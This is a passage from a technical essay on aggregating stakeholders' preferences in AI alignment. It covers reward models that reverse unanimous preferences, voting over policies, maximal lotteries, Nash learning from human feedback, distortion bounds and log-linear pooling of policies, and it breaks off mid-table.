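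The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin raised a more general objection to unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016). He points out that the Pareto principle treats people who share both a preference and the reasons for it the same as people who share only the preference. He calls agreement of the second kind "spurious unanimity" and argues that a group has no duty to preserve it. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

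The judges' agreement looks spurious in this sense, since each judge refuses damages for a reason the other two reject. But different reasons can be compatible. Suppose three groups of users want a chatbot to avoid insults, one for religious reasons, another because insults upset children, and a third because they waste time. All three could be right. This resembles List's example of citizens who want to protect a habitat for different reasons, and there seems little cause to discount their agreement. Mongin's objection is strongest when the reasons cannot all be true.

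Disagreements about facts often have this form. Suppose two firms share an AI agent that runs their joint venture. They dispute a contract, and each is 90% sure a court would rule in its favour. Winning is worth 1 to a firm, losing costs it 1, and each pays 0.1 in legal fees. Each firm expects to gain $0.9 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.7$, so both want the agent to file the lawsuit. If the agent averages the firms' beliefs and values separately, it gives each side a 50% chance of winning. The lawsuit's value, averaged across the two firms, is −0.1 whoever wins, so the agent doesn't file.

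No averaging method solves this in general. Nehring traces the conflict to an impossibility theorem that the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1979. The theorem applies to groups that derive their probabilities only from the members' probabilities and their values only from the members' values. If such a group also respects unanimity about both probabilities and what to do, it has to adopt one member's probabilities and ignore everyone else's.

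Policies trained separately for the two firms would both file the lawsuit, and so would any merger of those policies. Merging policies therefore preserves the firms' agreement, but that is a doubtful advantage here, because at least one firm is badly wrong about the court and together they are certain to lose 0.2 in fees. An agent that merges the firms' beliefs and their values separately would overrule both firms and save them that money.

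Developers usually can't tell spurious unanimity from genuine unanimity. A comparison between two responses records which one an annotator prefers but not why, so a reward model fitted to comparisons treats both kinds of unanimity alike.

### How a learned reward reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model that can give every response its own score ranks responses by Borda count, which respects unanimity. Real reward models have to score responses they have never seen, so they compute scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, analyse the simplest case. Each response $a$ has a known list of features $x_a$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(a) = \theta \cdot x_a$. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

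$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the reward model disagrees more strongly with them. Choosing $\ell(t) = \ln(1+e^t)$ gives the usual Bradley–Terry fit.

Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit, and a broad family of similar fits with convex losses, can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen even if every annotator gives a complete ranking and each ranking could be reproduced by some linear reward. Any one annotator's reward would respect the unanimous preference, but in these cases training does not find a linear reward that does.

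*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the mechanism with an example that needs only one evaluator. Suppose the two features are detail and clarity, measured relative to response b, and the evaluator cares twice as much about clarity. Developers limit the length of the weight vector to 1 and fit the weights to the evaluator's comparisons. With illustrative numbers, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the following rewards.

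| Response | Detail | Clarity | Value to the evaluator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The evaluator prefers c to b, but the fitted reward ranks b higher. Comparing a with b or c involves a large difference in detail, while comparing b with c involves only small differences. Because the length of the weight vector is limited, putting more weight on clarity would leave less for detail, and widening a's lead reduces the loss more than ordering b and c correctly does. The fitted weights are about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for clarity.

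Ge and colleagues do not limit the weights, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some annotators prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a very large gap between the rewards in either direction leads to a high loss. In their example, the features of a, b and c are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and everyone else ranks them in reverse.

The vote is the same on every pair in the order, so the Bradley–Terry fit places b exactly halfway between a and c. Responses a and b differ only in the first feature, by one unit. Responses b and c also differ by one unit in the first feature, which accounts for the whole gap between them, so the second feature gets a weight of zero.

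Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The minority prefers this copy to c because they dislike the first feature, and the majority prefers it because they care a great deal about the second. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy of c below c. Halpern and colleagues observe more generally that a unanimous comparison can lie in a direction that matters little to the overall fit.

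Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair, instead of the vote counts, still sometimes violates unanimity. Their own rule respects unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most head-to-head wins among those that a linear reward can place there without reversing any unanimous preference. When the majority verdicts form a ranking that a linear reward can represent, the rule reproduces that ranking. However, it requires solving a series of small optimisation problems instead of minimising one loss.

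Large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously, so a merged reward model seldom has a chance to contradict all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy think respecting unanimous agreement matters more when the stakeholders are a few criteria, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model that fails to do so could score a response higher even though it is worse on all three.

### More flexible rewards and better data

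Hollender and Kraiczy show that making a reward model more flexible does not by itself guarantee that it respects unanimous preferences. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $d$, they construct $d(d+1)+2$ responses, with two features each, on which the reward model reverses a preference shared by all three annotators. That is 4 responses for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with a suitable finite limit on the size of the parameters.

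Hollender and Kraiczy fix the reward model first and then construct data on which it fails, so their results don't show that a large model is likely to fail on ordinary data. They only conjecture that deeper networks and transformers can fail in the same way. Their proofs keep the features fixed, whereas developers often train the features together with the reward.

One repair changes the data instead of the model. Each comparison corresponds to a difference between two lists of features, which has a direction and a length. A linear reward provably respects unanimous preferences, even on responses outside the training data, if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length. The proof requires at least two annotators with different preferences and covers the Bradley–Terry loss. If the differences are longer in some directions than in others, the reward can still violate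 unanimity, even when the directions are evenly covered. When both conditions hold, the reward still may not follow the majority.

Developers can easily rescale every difference to the same length. Covering all directions is harder, since a language model may represent each response with hundreds or thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, but they don't say how many comparisons this would take.

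Sometimes no linear reward respects unanimity, however good the data. Suppose the only feature is length, and everyone prefers a medium answer to both a short one and a long one. A linear reward either rises or falls with length, so it always puts one of the extremes first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an exact test for this. For each preference that the reward must respect, take the features of the better response minus those of the worse one. A suitable linear reward exists if and only if no combination of these differences, with weights that are nonnegative and not all zero, cancels out to zero. In the example, "medium minus short" and "medium minus long" point in opposite directions and cancel. With $d$ features, such a conflict cannot occur among $d+1$ or fewer responses in general position, meaning that no accidental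 alignments reduce the number of independent directions. (Nasipuri and colleagues also note a wrong parameter vector in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

They then ask how far a reward must depart from linearity. Their method adds a separate correction to each response's score, keeping the total correction as small as possible while respecting every unanimous preference. It also respects the majority verdicts, except for some that it drops to break cycles. The corrections exist only for known responses, so a second version also adjusts the linear part to get as many of these comparisons right as possible.

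The test of the linear part alone used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups to deliberate on. In each of 500 sampled cases, five people had ranked four statements. The figures are the share of preferences that each reward reversed.

| | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% |
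| Second version of the new method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Reversals of unanimous preferences are therefore uncommon in these data, but they do occur outside specially built examples. The figures measure agreement with the rankings each method was fitted to, so they do not show how well either reward handles new statements.

### Whether merging policies helps

Conflicting reasons and restricted reward models cause separate failures. The judges' verdict would still be reversed if the court knew everyone's views perfectly, because voting on the premises causes the reversal. The example with detail and clarity has only one evaluator, so disagreement can't be the cause, and a more flexible reward model would remove the reversal.

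Merging policies by majority vote avoids the failure caused by conflicting reasons. If all three overseers' policies refuse, the merged policy refuses, whatever the overseers think about each criterion. With linear or log-linear pooling, if every policy makes one individual response more likely than another, the merged policy does too.

Log-linear pooling does not preserve every agreement about probabilities, as the earlier example with the compromise response showed. Nehring reports the same effect for beliefs. Both investors give the project a 9% chance of success, but log-linear pooling of their full forecasts gives it a 25% chance. Linear pooling keeps the 9%. Even a pool that preserves such agreements can be worse for every stakeholder than some other policy.

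Fitting each stakeholder's reward separately helps when reward models are restricted. In the example from Ge and colleagues, the members of each group agree with one another, and a linear reward can reproduce all of that group's comparisons. Scaling up such a reward brings the loss as close to zero as desired, while any reward that gets a comparison wrong has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on it. Separate fitting therefore ranks the copy of c above c for both groups. Developers can then merge the policies or, equally well, add the two rewards, because a sum with positive weights preserves a ranking that both rewards share. The advantage disappears if training penalises large weights or if annotators contradict themselves, because either one limits the weights again.

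Developers can also skip the reward model. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, a policy learns from pairwise preferences to produce responses that win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. With a fixed set of responses and no KL penalty, the exact solution never gives a response that everyone likes less than another available one, since moving its probability to the better response would win more often. In practice, one neural network predicts the preferences and another represents the policy. Each network has shared parameters, so the guarantee for the exact solution may not hold for the trained system.

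## Merging policies: votes on steps and votes on whole policies

A majority vote among separately trained policies is simple when they must reach one verdict, such as whether to refuse a request. But most AI agents take many linked steps, so stakeholders can vote either on each step or on complete policies. Voting on each step can produce a plan that everyone ranks last. Voting on complete policies avoids this, but there are far too many to list on a ballot. Researchers have addressed this problem in two ways, by measuring volumes of policies instead of counting them and by training a policy to win pairwise votes.

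### When every step wins and the plan fails

Suppose three stakeholders share an AI agent that maintains their website. The agent could add a search function, translate the pages and set up online payment, but its budget covers only two of these steps. If it attempts all three, the money runs out halfway and the site goes offline. Each stakeholder wants a different pair of steps.

| | Add search? | Translate? | Set up payment? |
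|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stakeholder 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stakeholder 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose each stakeholder values an offline site at 0 and a working site at 1, plus 1 for each completed step they want. Each then values their own plan at 3, either of the other two-step plans at 2, and doing nothing at 1. The majority's plan takes the site offline, so it is worth 0 to all three, although each of them voted for a plan that would have kept the site working.

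Judgment aggregation theory applies here because the votes are on yes-or-no propositions. The budget cannot cover "add search", "translate" and "set up payment" together, so they form a minimal inconsistent set of three. Dietrich and List's quota rule would require more than two thirds of the votes for each step. With three voters that means unanimity, so the agent would do nothing.

Voting step by step therefore resembles voting on premises, even though it merges policies. Voting between complete plans is closer to the conclusion-based procedure, and it never chooses the failed plan if the voting rule respects unanimity. Adding up the rewards also avoids the failure, since each two-step plan scores 7 in total and the failed plan scores 0.

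The example assumes that the stakeholders fix their plans in advance, but a trained policy can usually observe what the agent has already done. If the agent has added search and translated the pages, all three policies will vote against payment, because it would take the site offline. But the result now depends on the order of the steps, as it does for a committee that votes on one question at a time. It can be stakeholder 1's favourite plan if search comes first and translation second, or stakeholder 2's if payment comes first and search second.

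Voting on each step can go wrong even when every policy observes everything, because each policy learned to act as if it would also control the later steps. Suppose the agent first decides whether to rebuild a site and then picks one of three designs. Each stakeholder values a different design at 2 and the other two at −2, and leaving the site alone is worth 0. All three policies vote to rebuild, because rebuilding is worth 2 to each stakeholder if their own design follows. The vote on the design then splits three ways. If the tie is broken at random, each stakeholder's expected value is $(2-2-2)/3 \approx -0.67$, so all three would have preferred to leave the site alone.

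Random choice has a similar problem. If the agent draws one of the three original plans at random and follows it to the end, each stakeholder's expected value is 2.33. If it draws again at every step, it attempts all three steps about 30% of the time, and the expected value falls to 1.44. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) avoids this problem by averaging the policies' occupancy measures instead of their action probabilities. A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure but not in its action probabilities, so the averaged policy gives each stakeholder exactly the average of the separate policies' values.

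### What consistency means for a policy

A committee is inconsistent when it accepts propositions that cannot all be true. This test doesn't apply to a policy, which only assigns probabilities to actions. We could instead call a policy consistent if it is the best policy for some reward function.

With a KL penalty, almost every policy passes this test. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, and define the reward

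$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The best policy for a reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, which equals $\pi$ for this reward. For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, $\beta = 1$, and a merged policy gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The merged policy is then optimal for rewards of 0.41, −0.11 and −0.51. A policy with randomly chosen probabilities would also be optimal for some reward. The same construction works for tasks with many steps if the penalty applies at each step, so even a policy that takes the website offline 99.9% of the time is optimal for some reward.

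Without a penalty, the test is stricter for policies that randomise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the occupancy measures of all policies as a polytope, a solid with flat faces that may have many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Any reward is a linear function on this solid, so finding the best policy is a linear programme, and at least one corner is always optimal. A policy that randomises can be optimal only if the deterministic policies it mixes are optimal too. The 50–30–20 policy is optimal only if all three responses have the same reward, in which case every other policy is optimal as well.

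Every deterministic policy still passes the test, including the one that takes the site offline, because each is optimal under a reward of 1 for the actions it chooses and 0 for all others. The policy that takes the site offline is bad because it violates unanimity. The test can't detect this because it allows any reward, including one that no stakeholder holds. No sum of the stakeholders' own rewards with positive weights would favour that policy.

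### Ranks as volumes

Ordinary voting rules require each stakeholder to rank the options. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiment, an agent chose among 6 actions in each of 243 situations, which allows about $10^{189}$ deterministic policies. Nobody could rank that many, and policies that randomise add infinitely many more.

Their solution is to replace the rank of a policy with a volume. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the polytope of occupancy measures, the rank of policy $\pi$ for stakeholder $i$ is

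$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{d \in \mathcal{O} : \sum_{s,a} d(s,a) R_i(s,a) \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}.$$

This is the chance that the stakeholder likes $\pi$ at least as much as a policy drawn at random from the polytope. A rank of 0.9 means $\pi$ does at least as well as 90% of all policies. Doubling a stakeholder's rewards does not change any ranks, so the results do not depend on reward scale. Randomised algorithms can estimate such volumes efficiently.

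Using these ranks, Alamdari and colleagues adapt four ideas from voting theory. One is the proportional veto core, proposed by Hervé Moulin in 1981, which gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. Three of ten stakeholders can block a policy if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set fills more than 70% of the volume. Up to a small tolerance, there is always a policy that no group can block. To find one, the ten stakeholders take turns removing the part of the remaining polytope they like least, each taking away about a tenth of the original volume. The developers can then pick the remaining policy with the highest total value.

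The goal of quantile fairness is instead a policy that ranks high for everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy has a rank of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, for every stakeholder, no matter how many there are or how much they disagree. The proof uses Branko Grünbaum's 1960 theorem that any flat cut through a convex solid's centre of mass leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. The policy at the centre of mass therefore does at least as well as about 37% of all policies by every stakeholder's standards.

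No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose there are $\ell$ actions in a single situation, and each of $\ell$ stakeholders objects to a different one. Whatever the policy does, it takes somebody's hated action at least $1/\ell$ of the time, and that person's rank for the policy is at most $(1-1/\ell)^{\ell-1}$. This is 44% for three stakeholders and approaches 37% as the number grows. (The example in the paper gives each stakeholder a favourite action instead of a hated one. That would allow everyone a rank of 56% with three stakeholders, rising towards 63% as the number grows. Reversing the rewards repairs the argument, and the theorem stands.)

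The centre-of-mass policy does not depend on what the stakeholders want, so a much better one may exist. The algorithm tries a rank, calculates the value each stakeholder needs to reach it, and uses linear programming to check whether any policy meets all these minimums. It then raises or lowers the rank until it finds the highest one that a single policy can give every stakeholder.

### Approval and Borda count over policies

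Under approval voting, a stakeholder approves every policy whose rank reaches a threshold, and the policy with the most approvals wins. For thresholds up to 37%, the previous theorem guarantees that some policy is approved by everyone. Above 87.5%, finding the winner is NP-hard. At 100%, where stakeholders approve only policies that are optimal for them, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy with more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the largest possible number of approvals from $n$ stakeholders, unless P = NP.

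The proof for the 100% threshold takes a known hard problem, finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them, and turns it into an election. Each point becomes a stakeholder, and each link becomes a situation in which the two linked stakeholders want opposite actions. One policy can be perfect for a whole group only if no two of its members are linked, so finding the policy with the most approvals means finding the largest group without links. General-purpose optimisation software can still solve cases of moderate size.

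Borda count chooses the policy with the highest sum of ranks. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how hard this is to compute, but they show that quantile fairness gives an approximation. A policy that everyone ranks at 37% or higher has an average rank of at least 37%. Since no policy can have an average above 100%, that policy achieves at least 37% of the best possible Borda score.

### Testing the rules on warehouses

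The experiment simulates an inspector who can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. An unchecked warehouse can become risky and then have an incident. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points, multiplied by a randomly chosen scale, for an incident there. Alamdari and colleagues estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten versions of the environment.

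They report two measures, both computed after rescaling each stakeholder's values to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means that everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the values. Higher is better, and it falls to zero if any stakeholder's value is zero.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
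|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

In the group of five, each stakeholder cared about one warehouse. In the group of ten, each cared about a random selection. The sum of rewards gave almost no weight to one stakeholder, and the voting rules did much better on equality. But the researchers gave each stakeholder's rewards an arbitrary scale and added them without normalising. The table therefore shows how much damage arbitrary scales can do. It is not evidence that voting beats a sum of normalised rewards, which the researchers did not test.

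Each voting rule took less than ten minutes to run, after up to two hours of sampling. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of stakeholders, situations and actions will require better algorithms. Nobody could apply these methods directly to a language model, because its situations include every possible text.

Volumes also depend on how developers describe the actions. Suppose one stakeholder wants action *a* and another wants action *b*. The policy that maximises the lower of their two ranks gives each action a probability of 50%. If the developers instead list *b* as two identical actions, most policies in the enlarged polytope choose *a* less than half the time, so the old policy has a rank of 75% for the stakeholder who wants *a* and 25% for the other. The policy that maximises the lower rank now gives *a* a probability of only 29%, although neither stakeholder's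 preferences have changed. Adding copies of a response can similarly change the result of Borda count in reward learning.

### Later work on texts and lotteries

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies the veto core to choosing a single text from infinitely many. It measures a set of texts by how often a source, such as a language model, produces them, rather than by volume. Suppose the source writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Members of the minority who prefer every neutral summary to the insult can block it if they make up slightly more than 1% of the group. The Schulze rule, the voting method in the Habermas Machine, could choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it.

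Chooi and colleagues' algorithm finds an acceptable text by sampling texts and voters and asking the voters which texts they like least. They prove that, for an error tolerance of $\epsilon$, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples and questions, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can always succeed with substantially fewer. Halving the tolerance therefore requires roughly four times as many. In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze rule sometimes chose texts that were much easier to block. However, the guarantee depends on the model that writes the texts, so a group that distrusts that model has little reason to accept the result.

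A different way to remove reward scale is to multiply the stakeholders' values instead of adding them, which maximises Nash welfare. Mandal and Gan prove that this is essentially the only way to compare policies that meets four conditions, provided that every situation offers at least four actions:

- If a policy is better for someone and worse for nobody, it scores higher.
- Swapping the stakeholders' reward functions makes no difference.
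- If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two, made by averaging occupancy measures, scores the same as it does.
- A comparison between two policies depends only on the ratio of each stakeholder's values under them.

In the website example, each two-step plan has a product of $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$. Drawing one of the three plans at random gives each stakeholder an expected reward of 2.33, for a product of 12.7, so the lottery ranks higher under this rule. The sum of rewards is 7 either way. Changing the unit of one stakeholder's rewards does not affect how the product ranks policies, but adding a constant to them can. The product is also hard to optimise in an unknown environment, where Mandal and Gan show that the unavoidable losses during learning can grow exponentially with the number of stakeholders.

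*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses the same product to write a statement one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It judges policies by whether they are in the "ex-ante core", which means that no group can block them. A group can block a policy if it could make all its members better off by taking a share of the probability equal to its share of the population and using it as it likes. In a small test with three choices at each of four steps, the policy with the highest product stayed in the core however polarised the stakeholders became. The policy with the highest sum did not, and groups could block it more easily as polarisation increased.

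### Maximal lotteries and majority cycles

The rules above start from each stakeholder's reward function. Developers who have only pairwise comparisons can still vote over policies without fitting a reward, using a method called maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras introduced it in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, let

$$M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$$

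be the majority margin, the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p^*$ over responses that at least ties with every other lottery $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*,\; y' \sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0.$$

Such a lottery always exists. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick a response and the player whose response more people prefer wins. If majority preferences form a balanced cycle, as Ann, Bob and Chloé's do, the game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, and the lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

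When the margins in a cycle differ, the lottery gives the responses different probabilities. In the near-duplicate example, the margins are 0.28 for a over b, 0.28 for b over c and 0.10 for c over a. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a and c get 42% each and b gets 15%. Adding an exact copy of c changed the reward model's top-ranked response from a to b, but in the lottery it only splits c's 42% between the two copies. Halpern and colleagues warn that copies with tiny differences can still change the lottery.

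Unlike a reward model, a maximal lottery doesn't rank the responses, so it never ranks one above another that a majority prefers. But two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

When one response beats every other head-to-head, the lottery always selects it. In the 60–30–10 example, that response is a, whereas the reward model scored b higher. So when a majority agrees on a favourite, maximal lotteries don't protect a minority like the 40% who rank a last.

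Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models, usually by training a policy against its own earlier versions. With a KL penalty, the quantity that $\pi$ tries to raise and its opponent $\pi'$ tries to lower is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This game has exactly one equilibrium. People compare finished responses, so a plan like the one that takes the website offline would lose every vote. The method is hard to classify as either merging rewards or merging policies, because it ranks policies by how people vote between them but needs no separate policy for each stakeholder.

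The details of training can change the voting rule. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) analyses agents that each optimise their own policy against the others' policies. Two design choices, including which policy each agent is penalised for moving away from, determine whether the network follows a scoring rule such as Borda count or a rule that always picks the response that wins every head-to-head vote, if there is one. An agent that optimises harder also has more influence on the result, even if all agents receive equal attention.

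### How much welfare the two routes can lose

Comparisons do not show how strongly people feel, so any method that relies on them may choose a response with a low average reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each person's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a sharpness $\eta$ multiplies the difference between the two rewards. (They write the sharpness as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The distortion of a method is the highest average reward that any policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the method's policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method's policy can achieve as little as half the highest possible average reward.

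If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The Nash route achieves exactly this limit. The ordinary reward route without a KL penalty, which ends up choosing the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most $D(\eta)^2$. Its exact worst case is unknown, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always worse than $D(\eta)$ with three or more responses, and that it grows at least as fast as $\eta$.

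| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the Nash route | Upper limit for the reward route, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Both routes get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better option doesn't reveal how much better it is. When people hesitate between two options, they show that the difference is small.

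An example with $\eta = 5$ shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always picks a, and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so a wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses are also even. The data therefore barely distinguish a from the rest, and with many responses a method has little chance of finding it. Response a has an average reward of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, so choosing one of the others reduces the average reward by a factor of 2.5, close to the limit of 2.53.

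The proof for the Nash route is short. Let $L = 1/4$ be the slope of the curve $1/(1+e^{-t})$ at zero, and let $\ell$ be its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. The curve flattens as it rises, so $\ell$ is smaller than $L$. For any two rewards $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, this gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(u-v)}} - \frac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(L u - \ell v).$$

Let $u$ be the reward of a response from the Nash policy and $v$ the reward of a response from the best possible policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, so the left side of the inequality is at least zero on average. The right side must then be too, so the best policy's average reward is at most $L/\ell = D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's. The proof for the reward route has to use the inequality twice, which produces the square.

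### When the policy must stay near the reference

The gap widens when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. The Nash route keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy that stays equally close. The distortion of the reward route can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and it has no limit if developers choose comparison pairs in certain unbalanced ways. The same results apply to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

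The exponential case involves three responses, here with illustrative numbers and $\eta = 10$.

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Suppose c appears in the comparison data 10,000 times as often as a or b. The reward model then scores a and b almost entirely by how they do against c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b wins 0.10% of the time and a wins 0.06%, so b gets the higher score. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the trained policy can't move far towards c and is left with a and b. The reward route favours b, even though a is worth about a hundred times as much. The Nash route compares a and b directly and favours a, which wins 73% of the votes between them.

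This failure occurs only when the responses that people compared differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the reward route can do when the two match. All of these figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much welfare a typical training run loses.

The results also measure success by average reward, which assumes that everyone's rewards share a common scale. A developer who knew those rewards could add them up and choose the best policy by this measure. The Nash route beats ordinary reward learning on it only because the developer sees only comparisons, not the rewards themselves.

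A good average can hide poor results for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that can give different groups different responses. With enough data, it achieves the $D(\eta)$ guarantee for every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person. Among six overlapping groups, the worst-served had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, which trains on the population as a whole. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better under random choice than under ordinary Nash learning.

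Their method works because people with different tastes can drink different coffees. It would not help the owners of the shared website, who must all accept the same two steps.

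## When the two routes give the same policy

In the overseers example, a policy trained on the merged reward copied the competitor's reviews, while a majority of the separately trained policies refused. The two routes disagreed because the second counted policies as votes. Suppose developers instead train each stakeholder's policy from the same reference policy with the same KL penalty, then combine the policies by log-linear pooling. If each policy is exactly optimal, the result is the policy they would have got by training on the weighted sum of the rewards. This theorem is about policies, so it doesn't rely on an analogy with committees, but trained models meet its strict conditions only roughly.

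### The identity

Let the weights $w_i$ sum to one. As before, stakeholder $i$'s best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_i(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z_i(x)$ for each prompt.

Raising each policy to the power $w_i$ and multiplying gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}.$$

The reference policy appears only once because the weights sum to one. The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling removes it. The pool is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}$, where $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ is the merged reward, so the pool is the best policy for that reward.

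The identity holds because $\beta \log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r_i$ minus a constant for each prompt, as we saw in the test for consistent policies. Taking the geometric mean of the policies averages their log probabilities, and so averages their rewards. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves, so it gives a different result.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship to combine language models. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) also shows how far any other policy falls short of the log-linear pool $p$. The average merged reward minus the KL penalty is exactly $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p)$ lower for a policy $\mu$ than for $p$.

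### A compromise both stakeholders like

Suppose an assistant can give one of three responses, X, Y and Z. The first stakeholder values them at 10, 9 and 0, and the second at 0, 9 and 10. The stakeholders have equal weight, so the merged rewards are 5, 9 and 5. The reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, and $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | X | Y | Z | Value to stakeholder 1 | Value to stakeholder 2 |
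|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1's | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 9.73 | 2.42 |
| Stakeholder 2's | 0.003% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 2.42 | 9.73 |
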